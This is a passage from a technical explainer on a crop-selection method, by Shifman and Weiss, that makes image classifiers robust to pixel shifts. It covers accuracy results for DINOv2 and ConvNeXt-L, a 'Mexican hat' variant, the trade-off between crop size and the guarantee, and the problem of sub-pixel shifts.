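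The test pictures also suit the method, because their objects are never right at the edge and ImageNet objects tend to be large. A small object in the corner of a street scene would be much easier to miss. In a picture with several objects, the choice of crop may affect which one determines the predicted label. On Places365 scenes, where no single object defines the label, crop selection lowered DINOv2's score by between 1 and 3.5 points.

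The second version of the method is meant to find objects, using a "Mexican hat" filter that responds to regions that stand out from their surroundings. It brought DINOv2 to 82.43%, no better than the random score, and helped ConvNeXt-L by less than a point. Larger crops are less likely to reduce accuracy, but they weaken the guarantee. With 224-pixel crops from a 256-pixel picture, Shifman and Weiss expect no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary classifiers, but the formula guarantees only $(31/35)^2$, or 78%, for one-pixel shifts. With the same crops from a 512-pixel picture, it would guarantee 97%. Crop selection is therefore most attractive when the original photograph is much larger than the classifier's input.

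### Shifts by part of a pixel

Shifman and Weiss test only whole-pixel shifts and leave fractional ones to later work. Their guarantee requires the shifted image to contain an exact copy of the chosen crop. After a half-pixel shift, no exact copy exists, which is also why adaptive grids fail on such shifts. Sensor noise also prevents an exact copy, even if the camera doesn't move.

The random score is probably more fragile than the Mexican hat score, because taking a remainder can turn a tiny change in the sum into a large change in the score. The Mexican hat score varies smoothly, so its highest point should usually stay in nearly the same place. The classifier would still receive a crop shifted by half a pixel, which can change the label an ordinary network predicts. An alias-free network would be better suited to this remaining shift, but it would train much more slowly.
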